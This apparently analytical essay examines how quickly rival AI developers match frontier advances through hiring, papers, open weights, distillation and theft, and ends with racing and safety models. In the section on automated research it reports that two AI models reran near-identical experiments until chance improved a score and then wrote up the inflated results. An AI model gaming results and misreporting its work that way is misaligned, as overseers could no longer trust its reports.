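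Meta saved money by waiting. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta's final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for OpenAI's, mainly because newer chips did more work per dollar. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals were about $6 million for Meta and $49 million for OpenAI.

EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, also tried to copy GPT-3 but couldn't get enough compute. The model it released in February 2022 took about a third as much compute to train as GPT-3 and performed worse. The group saved about a month by adopting GPT-3's published settings instead of testing its own. It lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training code, and another month because it had to assemble its own data.

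Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle to matching GPT-3, followed by expertise in training large models. Data and ideas were not serious obstacles. An average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, although salaries don't fully reflect how hard it was to find people with this expertise.

Expertise and compute could partly substitute for each other. Rethink Priorities estimates that with a compute budget of about $2 million, only the best three to seven AI laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3, because they had the strongest teams and their own chips. With about $10 million, it estimates, four people with two years' experience between them could have done it, because they could have paid for more failed attempts. Hiring someone from OpenAI could therefore have reduced the compute a rival needed, but the study doesn't separate the value of skilled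 people from that of owning chips.

The study also offers little evidence on whether hiring spreads secrets. Cottier left out leaks by staff because they didn't seem to have mattered so far. All nine case-study models came with published training details, so a recruit had less to reveal than a recruit would today, when the leading companies publish much less. Anthropic, which employed several of the people behind GPT-3, would be the most useful comparison. One outside guess is that it had privately matched GPT-3 by mid-2021, about six months after it started, but nobody has confirmed this.

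### GPT-4

OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4. It published test results and sold access to the model, but withheld its size, training data and method. GPT-4 then topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for roughly a year, Stewart reports, and no model since has led for as long. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended the lead in March 2024.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI more than a year and a half before it finished training GPT-4, so they knew how OpenAI worked but couldn't have learned the model's final recipe there. Later recruits might have known more. Still, Anthropic, whose founders had helped build GPT-3, passed GPT-4 in March 2024, only two months before the first Chinese developer did.

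Compute probably explains much of the delay. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. Few companies had the chips for a run of that size in 2023.

The difference between 12 and 14 months is also too small to rely on. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4's score is about 121 to 133, so a modest correction could move either date by months.

### AlphaFold 2 and o1

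Two other advances needed much less new compute, and rivals came close to both within months without any known help from former employees.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. At a scientific competition at the end of November 2020, DeepMind revealed how accurate it was but described it only in outline. Outsiders knew that a single trained system turned sets of related protein sequences into a finished shape, and that it used attention, the mechanism behind the transformer. They didn't know the exact design, how DeepMind measured errors during training, or its other training innovations.

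A small academic team built a system called RoseTTAFold from these hints. Its paper appeared on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full account. From a published chart, Epoch AI read accuracy scores of 80.3 out of 100 for RoseTTAFold and 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, which puts RoseTTAFold about twice as far from a perfect score. The team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, using what Epoch AI estimates was roughly half of AlphaFold 2's compute. The team had reproduced much of the advance, but some of AlphaFold 2's accuracy probably came from details DeepMind had withheld.

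DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, and DeepSeek published its method. OpenAI had disclosed that it used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, to teach o1 to reason. It had also shown that results improved with more training and more thinking time, but it hid o1's full reasoning and did not publish its training method.

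DeepSeek could move quickly because it built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model it had released less than four weeks earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations to train and R1 about 4.0 × 10^24 in total, so teaching the model to reason added only about a fifth to the compute. A developer that wanted to match o1 could start from a model it had already built, whereas matching GPT-4 in 2023 meant paying for an entire training run of unprecedented size.

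Epoch AI's essay repeats a claim, heard "through word of mouth", that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The essay names no source. The claim may also refer to a small prototype, because Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until 24 February 2025, more than five months after o1's preview. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show how Anthropic did it. The company might have learned the method from former OpenAI staff, or might already have been working on something similar.

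### Claude Mythos Preview

The fastest match in the table was probably not a reproduction. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. The company disclosed what the model could do but not how to build it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, passed 52.4 percent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a long simulated attack on a company network with no active defences.

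Two weeks was far too short for OpenAI to train GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement. Even if someone had told OpenAI about Mythos Preview in late February, when Anthropic's staff got access, it would have had only two months. The two companies must have been working towards similar models at the same time. That fits UK AISI's view that cyber skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, since both companies were already pursuing those improvements. Researchers who changed jobs may have carried ideas between the companies earlier, but no public evidence settles this.

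The match also didn't last. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same simulated attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

Moonshot AI, which had much less compute, had not matched Mythos Preview's cyber skills by July. Its model Kimi K3 completed the first simulation in one of ten attempts. It did better on other work, and by scaling01's count it beat Claude Fable 5, the public model of similar strength to Mythos Preview, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose.

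### Where the time goes

To reproduce a major model, a rival has to at least learn that the advance is possible and worth pursuing, work out the method, obtain the compute, and train the model. A new hire can shorten some of these steps much more than others.

Until a lab announces a result, a recruit from that lab can give a rival a useful head start by revealing that the result is possible. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published the paper. OpenAI also held GPT-4 for about seven months before announcing it. Someone who left in the first week of either period could have given a new employer half a year's warning.

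A recruit can probably save a rival the most time in working out the method, provided the originator has kept it secret. RoseTTAFold's team spent four weeks of its seven months on training and must have spent much of the rest on the design. A member of the AlphaFold team could have told them most of what they were trying to discover. The saving would have been small for GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing all of a model's training settings saves a copier only 8 percent of the compute. Meta's project took only 45 days apart from training, so a recruit could not have saved more than that once the project had begun.

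Researchers can't bring compute to a new employer, but they can help it waste less on failed experiments, and a well-known recruit may help it raise money to buy more.

The training run is the hardest part to shorten. Gopher's took 38 days and OPT-175B's took 33, and frontier runs may now take about three months. An experienced engineer can help a little by keeping the chips busier, and could save more time by preventing a run from failing halfway. EleutherAI got about 38 percent of its chips' theoretical speed, while Google got about 50 percent with PaLM. Going from 38 to 50 percent would cut a 13-week run to about ten weeks.

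These parts can overlap, so saving time on one doesn't always shorten the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs six months to obtain chips and four months to work out a method, and does both at once. Training then takes three months, for a total of nine. A recruit who cuts the work on the method to one month saves no time, because the company is still waiting for its chips. If the company already has the chips, the same recruit cuts the total from seven months to four.

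The evidence on hiring may look mixed partly because some companies lack compute and others lack know-how. Anthropic had former OpenAI staff but still took a year to match GPT-4, probably because it needed more compute. A company with plenty of idle chips but no good method could save months by hiring the right person.

### How a demonstration speeds rivals up

Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough can produce a "four minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories realise they can do the same and start working on it. The phrase refers to Roger Bannister, who in 1954 became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. John Landy beat Bannister's time within seven weeks.

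The effect is practical as well as psychological. Before GPT-3, a company that wanted to train a model of that size had to risk millions of dollars on an approach that might not work. Afterwards, it knew that the approach worked and roughly how much compute it took. It could justify moving people and chips from other projects, and it had a reason to keep going when its first attempts failed. The Glasgow physicists had the same reason to keep trying to reproduce the Moscow sapphire measurements.

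Cottier's study has the best evidence on what helped rivals reproduce major AI models. It lists publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped rivals up, ahead of donated compute and free software. DeepMind and Google could already have built such a model but had not realised how useful it would be. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought their work on large language models forward by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

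People seem to have responded more to seeing GPT-3 work than to reading about it. OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper so that it wouldn't attract attention, and for six weeks after publication, web searches for the model stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their later peak. They surged in July 2020, when early users began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software. But public excitement may not have prompted DeepMind and Google to respond, since their researchers could read the paper and may have heard about the model earlier. Cottier couldn't separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and inside information.

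The fastest followers may also have been close to succeeding on their own. Landy had run within three seconds of four minutes before Bannister broke the record, and DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. A former Google engineer told Cottier that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. If a rival would have succeeded two months later anyway, the demonstration saved it at most two months.

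Knowing that something is possible is also sometimes not enough, as Meta's 15-month delay in following DeepSeek-R1 illustrates.

If demonstrations speed rivals up as much as Cottier thinks, a company can shorten its lead by showing what its model can do, even if no employees leave. Keeping the model secret would avoid this, but the company would then depend more on keeping its staff, because each of them would know something outsiders did not.

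### Whether delays have shortened since 2020

The delays in the table have not fallen steadily. The first American or British rival took seven months to match GPT-3, 12 months to match GPT-4 and about two weeks to match Mythos Preview on cyber tests. For o1, the nearest measure is the time it spent at the top of Epoch AI's index, a little over three months.

Chinese developers also took less time to catch up with later models. Twenty-six months after GPT-3, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University announced GLM-130B, which Rethink Priorities judged probably better than GPT-3, although another Chinese company may have had a comparable model after 17 months. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4 and four months to come close to o1.

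Some of the apparent shortening of delays comes from when companies choose to announce their models. Counting from the end of GPT-3's training to the end of Gopher's gives a delay of about 14 months, twice the figure in the table. For Mythos Preview, counting from the day Anthropic's staff got access gives two months instead of two weeks. OpenAI probably finished o1 before announcing it, so the true delay for R1 was probably longer than four months unless DeepSeek held its model back for just as long. Measured this way, recent delays still look shorter, but by less.

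A larger set of models also suggests faster competition. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. But time at the top doesn't measure how long rivals take to reproduce an advance. The Decoder points out that the jumps between leading models have become smaller and more frequent. If two companies each switch from releasing a large improvement every six months to a small one every two, the lead will change hands more often even if neither learns from the other any faster.

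Rivals have probably become quicker at matching advances since GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and went unmatched for a year. Several companies now have the compute and experienced teams that only OpenAI had then. The evidence for a trend going back to 2020 is weak. It rests on only five well-known advances, and these differ so much in what rivals needed to reproduce them that the next one could easily take longer. For example, scaling01 forecasts that Chinese developers will need 11 months to match Mythos Preview, nearly three times as long as DeepSeek took to match o1.

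## Routes that do not need a researcher to move

Rivals came close to matching o1 and AlphaFold 2 within months, without any known help from former employees. Even if no AI researcher changed jobs, rivals would still learn from papers, released weights, model outputs and, occasionally, stolen files. Companies can limit some of these routes, and several have begun to.

### Fewer papers from industry

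Researchers who join companies publish less. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs and pay. By 2019, 68 percent of these researchers worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001, but industry produced only about a third of AI papers.

Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left a university for a company between 2004 and 2018 with people of the same age and field who moved between universities, to isolate the effect of moving to industry. Three years later, those who had gone into industry were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year and receiving 530 percent more patents than those who had stayed in universities. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few academics patent anything. The chance of receiving at least one patent in a given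 year rose by only six percentage points. The two groups had been on similar paths before they moved, although some people may have chosen industry because they were tired of writing papers.

Patents also make methods public, but slowly. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, which is longer than nearly all the leads measured so far. When labs publish fewer papers and file more patents, a rival trying to catch up within months therefore loses more than it gains.

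Hiring can lengthen some leads. When a professor joins OpenAI, OpenAI gains what the professor knows, but everyone else loses the papers the professor would have written. Studies that measure only what recruits bring to their new employer do not count this loss.

Company rules have cut publication further. Google DeepMind has a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that it considers strategic. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company's researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. The leading companies usually match each other in less than six months, so a rival may well have found a method independently by the time it reads the embargoed paper.

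DeepSeek publishes much more. Besides its recipe for R1, it has described MLA, a form of attention that needs less memory, and GRPO, a training method that scores each of a model's answers against its other answers to the same question. In the same month that R1 came out, Moonshot AI published how it trained its own early reasoning model, Kimi k1.5.

The leaders can read these papers too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower finds a quarter of all improvements, and that the leader gets them five months sooner because the follower publishes them. By the lag formula, the follower's lag then grows by about half a month. That may be worthwhile if the papers help the follower recruit.

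Secrecy at the leading companies has a larger effect because it makes their staff more valuable to rivals. According to the lag formula, hiring shortens a lead far more when the other routes are slow, so an embargo at DeepMind gives rivals another reason to hire its staff.

### What released weights reveal

People who download an open-weight model can run it, train it further, and see its design, such as the number of layers and how it splits work among specialised parts. They can also have it generate as many answers as their chips allow and train other models on those answers, without the developer noticing.

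People who download a model's weights get a working model, but they learn much less about how to build a better one. The weights are the end result of training, and nobody can work back from them to a full list of the data, the order in which the model saw it, or the experiments that failed. The developer would have to publish those separately, and most open-weight developers publish only some of them.

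A rival can still skip the most expensive part of the work by starting from someone else's weights. Teaching DeepSeek-V3 to reason added only about a fifth to its training compute, so a company that could never have afforded to train V3 could have downloaded it and attempted the reasoning training itself. Recent estimates put the best open model three to seven months behind the frontier. A company with enough chips to adapt that model need not fall much further behind, though it cannot overtake the frontier by this means alone.

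This protection lasts only while strong developers keep releasing weights. Epoch AI notes that Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, while Alibaba has recently leaned toward closed models.

### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects the answers. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to produce the same text. In the original version, the student also copied the probability the teacher gave to each possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, so rivals have to use a cruder version.

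DeepSeek tried this openly, using R1 as the teacher and several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models as students. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI lists. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
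| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student solved most of the MATH problems, but it scored nearly two thirds lower than R1 on AIME and just over half lower on GPQA. A single benchmark can therefore make distillation look far more complete than it is. The table also understates the size gap between R1 and its students, because R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each word but has 671 billion in total. The largest student is about a twentieth of R1's full size.

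In its R1 paper, DeepSeek also compared distillation with applying R1's trial-and-error training directly to a small model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6 percent on AIME when trained on R1's answers, but only 47 percent when trained by trial and error without them. Distillation worked much better for this model, but it required a stronger model to learn from.

Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It is less clear how much compute distillation saves. One of Epoch AI's better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size using a sixth as many training tokens, although distillation was only one part of its training.

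### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but in February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of distilling the model. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

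According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did more than collect Claude's answers. It also had Claude grade responses, so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Hiring someone takes far longer, but a recruit can tell a rival about a model months before it is released and outsiders can query it.

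Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check its published description of this evidence against the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the three companies, and it argues that their campaigns strengthen the case for chip export controls, which it has long supported.

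If the counts are right, distillation from Claude probably mattered much more to MiniMax than to DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times what it takes to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were the same length, it would have obtained only about 1 billion. That is too little to explain much of DeepSeek's progress, unless DeepSeek had many more accounts that Anthropic missed.

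On 22 July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. He presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

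Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post and reports that other researchers called the accusations "political" and "reckless". Some pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so distillation may break a company's terms of service without being theft.

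Xian's argument from timing is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before Kimi K3. Five weeks is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, but a developer can distil after the main training run, and collecting a few billion tokens would not take long. Moonshot could also have used answers from older Claude models, as Anthropic's February accusation implies. The government's claim is therefore possible but unproven.

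Kimi K3's uneven scores provide some indirect evidence about training one model on another's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model did badly on cyberattack tasks because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for them, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few good examples. The American models scored well partly because the British and American institutes tested them with these filters switched off. But Kimi K3 was also far behind on the hardest mathematics problems, which Anthropic has no obvious reason to block, and a shortage of compute would explain both weaknesses.

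Anthropic said in its February post that it had built software to spot the repetitive questions typical of distillation, was sharing warning signs with other AI companies, and had tightened checks on the educational, security research and start-up accounts that fraudsters used most. It said it was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for ordinary customers. Such measures seem to work to some extent, since the reported delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was partly due to better blocking. A company can close the route almost completely by keeping its best model private, but then it can't sell the model.

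### Why answers are not enough for the next advance

A teacher model's answers give examples of good work on the questions it was asked, but very little information about the data, practice tasks and failed experiments that produced the model. The student's developer may therefore end up with a strong model but no better idea of how to improve it.

Epoch AI cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that reasoning well across many settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer that distils still has to build the practice environments and run that training itself. Epoch AI also suspects that distilled models are often overfitted to particular benchmarks. OpenAI's own "mini" models, for example, do worse than their teacher models on tasks that require remembering many facts.

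A company that depends on distillation also has to wait for each new teacher model, so distillation can help it catch up quickly but not take the lead. A researcher hired from the leader can help choose the next experiment but cannot bring millions of Claude's answers. A follower therefore gains most from combining distillation with hiring.

### Theft

Theft becomes public less often than distillation. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said Ding had copied thousands of pages of confidential files while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files were about the computing systems Google uses to train its models, and nobody has publicly linked them to a particular Chinese model. Trade-secret suits between American companies also have not shown that stolen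 files changed who leads. A thief who took a frontier model's weights would immediately erase its developer's lead in that model, but would learn little more about building the next one than someone who downloads an open model.

### What would still spread if nobody changed jobs

The lag formula can roughly estimate how far behind a follower would be without hiring. In this example, the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and distillation makes that compute three times as effective, in line with Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows the gap severalfold. The table uses the same invented rates as before. Papers, gossip and the follower's own experiments together deliver either two improvements a year (fast) or 0.5 (slow), and recruits deliver one a year.

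| Other routes | Distillation | Lag if people change jobs (months) | Lag if nobody does (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | works | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Fast | blocked | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| Slow | works | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Slow | blocked | 13.4 | 19.9 |

In the first row, the follower trails by seven months, which is also the average lag Epoch AI measured for Chinese models. Blocking distillation would lengthen this lag by nearly five months, while a complete freeze on job moves would add less than one month. When the leaders are secretive and the routes are slow, a freeze adds six and a half months, more than blocking distillation does.

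The threefold figure is only a guess. Blocking distillation would add three months if distillation doubled the value of the follower's compute, and seven months if it increased that value fivefold. The formula also applies this bonus permanently and to every skill, though a student model learns little about tasks its teacher model cannot do or questions it refuses to answer. The table therefore probably overstates how much distillation helps with the skills that companies filter.

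### When AI agents do the research

These estimates assume that people hold the know-how. But AI agents now do part of the research at the leading companies, and a company keeps its agents when researchers leave. If the agents make the discoveries and keep the records, departing researchers can pass on only the parts they followed closely.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how much work the company's researchers delegate to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable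 tasks.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Engineers learn to watch a large run for signs of trouble through experience, and they rarely write down what they know. If agents can do most of this monitoring, a rival gains less by hiring the engineer.

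Agents seem to contribute less to ideas, though this may be changing. When OpenAI's researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, but they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' judgement.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could make a discovery from start to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better training method. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after adjusting for slower training, apparently by copying older work. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.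 Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the inflated results.

Newer models were probably trained on the paper, but they didn't match it either. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial copy of the method. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several poor results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Collins' laser builders fell short too when they worked from published articles, so a paper may leave out something that readers need, however hard they work. The models may also have stopped too early.

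OpenAI's results and Epoch AI's are compatible. OpenAI counted pieces of work that its researchers had already defined and thought worth delegating, while Epoch AI asked for a complete discovery and compared the results with only one method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar distinction between tasks where success is easy to verify and research as a whole. For now, people supply most of the judgement that a rival would want to hire, while agents are taking over much of the work of carrying it out.

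Automation could lengthen leads even before agents have good ideas of their own. According to The Rundown AI, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

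By the lag formula, faster progress in methods barely changes a follower's lag as long as the improvements still reach it. The lag grows if agents also keep more discoveries inside the company. Suppose agents raise the leader's progress in methods from threefold to ninefold a year, and the leak time doubles from six months to a year. The lag of a follower with a third of the leader's compute then grows from 7.3 months to 10.4.

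Rivals can rent many of the same agents once the leader puts them on sale, so part of the leader's advantage lasts only from the start of internal use until release. For the Claude Mythos generation, that period was more than three months. The leader's records of past experiments stay private for longer.

Automation may also make each remaining researcher more important. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If companies shrank their teams, fewer people could leave, but each would have directed more of the work and know more of the results. The agents and their records are also files, so a thief could copy at once what a rival would otherwise have to hire a whole team to learn.

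## What short leads mean for racing and for safety

A leading developer's safety margin is the time it can spend on safety work before a rival overtakes it. The margin can't be longer than the lead, so a researcher who takes a leader's methods to a rival reduces the time the leader could spend on safety. Whether this makes AI more dangerous depends on how developers behave when rivals are close, and models of technology races differ on this.

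### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

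A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means teams differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners gains them relatively little.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's level of safety is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

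where Δ is its lead over the second team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full precautions would cost a developer six months. A developer with a two-month lead has a Δ of one third, so it takes a third of the full precautions if enmity is 1 and two thirds if enmity is 0.5. A developer with a seven-month lead takes full precautions in both cases.

The table gives the probability of disaster that the model's formulas produce when μ is 2.

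| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, though extra teams can lower it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. Knowing about capabilities also raises the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead, while teams that know nothing have no particular reason to gamble. But when μ and enmity are both low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

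Researchers who change jobs can shrink the lead, start new teams, and tell a new employer how far along their old one is. In this model, all three usually increase the danger. But the model assumes that one team wins everything and that nobody learns anything by waiting.

### When a close race is safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

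p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is how decisive a small advantage is. When m is 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 65 percent of the time. As m grows, the result approaches that of the older model.

The effect of knowing a rival's capability depends on luck. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous if m is above 6 and safer if it is below. They cite the missile race of the 1950s as a case where ignorance did harm. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

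Small leads in AI have not been decisive so far, since the leading developer keeps changing. If that continues, it is probably safer for developers to know how advanced their rivals are. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a small lead could become decisive, and the older result would apply.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two competing states that gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can either deploy a technology or wait until it understands it better. A state runs the highest risk when it deploys the most powerful version it can build, but with more knowledge it can reach the same performance more safely.

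In Stafford and colleagues' model, a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A competitor with no real chance gives up, and one that is level can be careful and still have a chance of winning. The dangerous competitor is far enough behind to need a gamble but capable enough for the gamble to work. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. The laggard takes this gamble only when enmity is high. With moderate enmity, it waits, and the risk rises if it catches up.

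In all three models, enmity never makes a race safer. Their results for close races differ mainly because their assumptions about waiting differ. Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability at the start, so a cautious team can lose its position but not improve it. If Stafford and colleagues are right, a recruit who brings a desperate follower level with the leader may reduce the danger, while one who gives a hopeless follower a chance increases it.

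*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) found that people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. This is some evidence for the idea of a dangerous laggard, although a company's board may not behave like the players of a game.

### When rivals can slow down together

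Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, which is slower than full-speed development. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is constant, both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever when

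λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the yearly rate of disaster, and α − β is how fast each company's profits grow if both race. Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed and racing would make profits grow at 40 percent a year. The threshold for λ is then 20 percent a year. Companies that cared only about profit would prefer racing to slowing down until the chance of disaster reached nearly one in five every year.

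When the risk is high enough, the model has an equilibrium in which the leader runs ahead to a certain point and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Secrecy makes this equilibrium harder to sustain, because a company that can hide its progress for some months can build a large lead before its rival responds, and so has more reason to cheat. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches the related result that when the risk is high, companies want to stop only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring leads each to wait for the other to stop first. Researchers who change jobs could help by making progress harder to hide.

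*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how competition affects the risk of catastrophe in the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of compute they could all use for research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model cannot confirm them. The results do suggest that speed matters more than the amount of compute devoted to safety. If the companies kept racing but each had to give a quarter of its compute to safety, the chance would fall only to 53.6 percent.

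### The argument for a long lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States needs a healthy lead over China, partly so that it can use some of that lead to work on safety when AI becomes dangerous. The AI Futures Project told a similar story in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In it, the leading American company stops relying on a system it can't trust and builds safer ones, while the government gives the company most of its American rivals' computing power so that it stays ahead of China. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules.

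The safety argument needs at least four premises:

- Safety work takes time that a hurried developer doesn't have.
- The lead is at least as long as the work takes.
- The leader spends its lead on safety.
- Trying to get a lead doesn't make rivals race harder.

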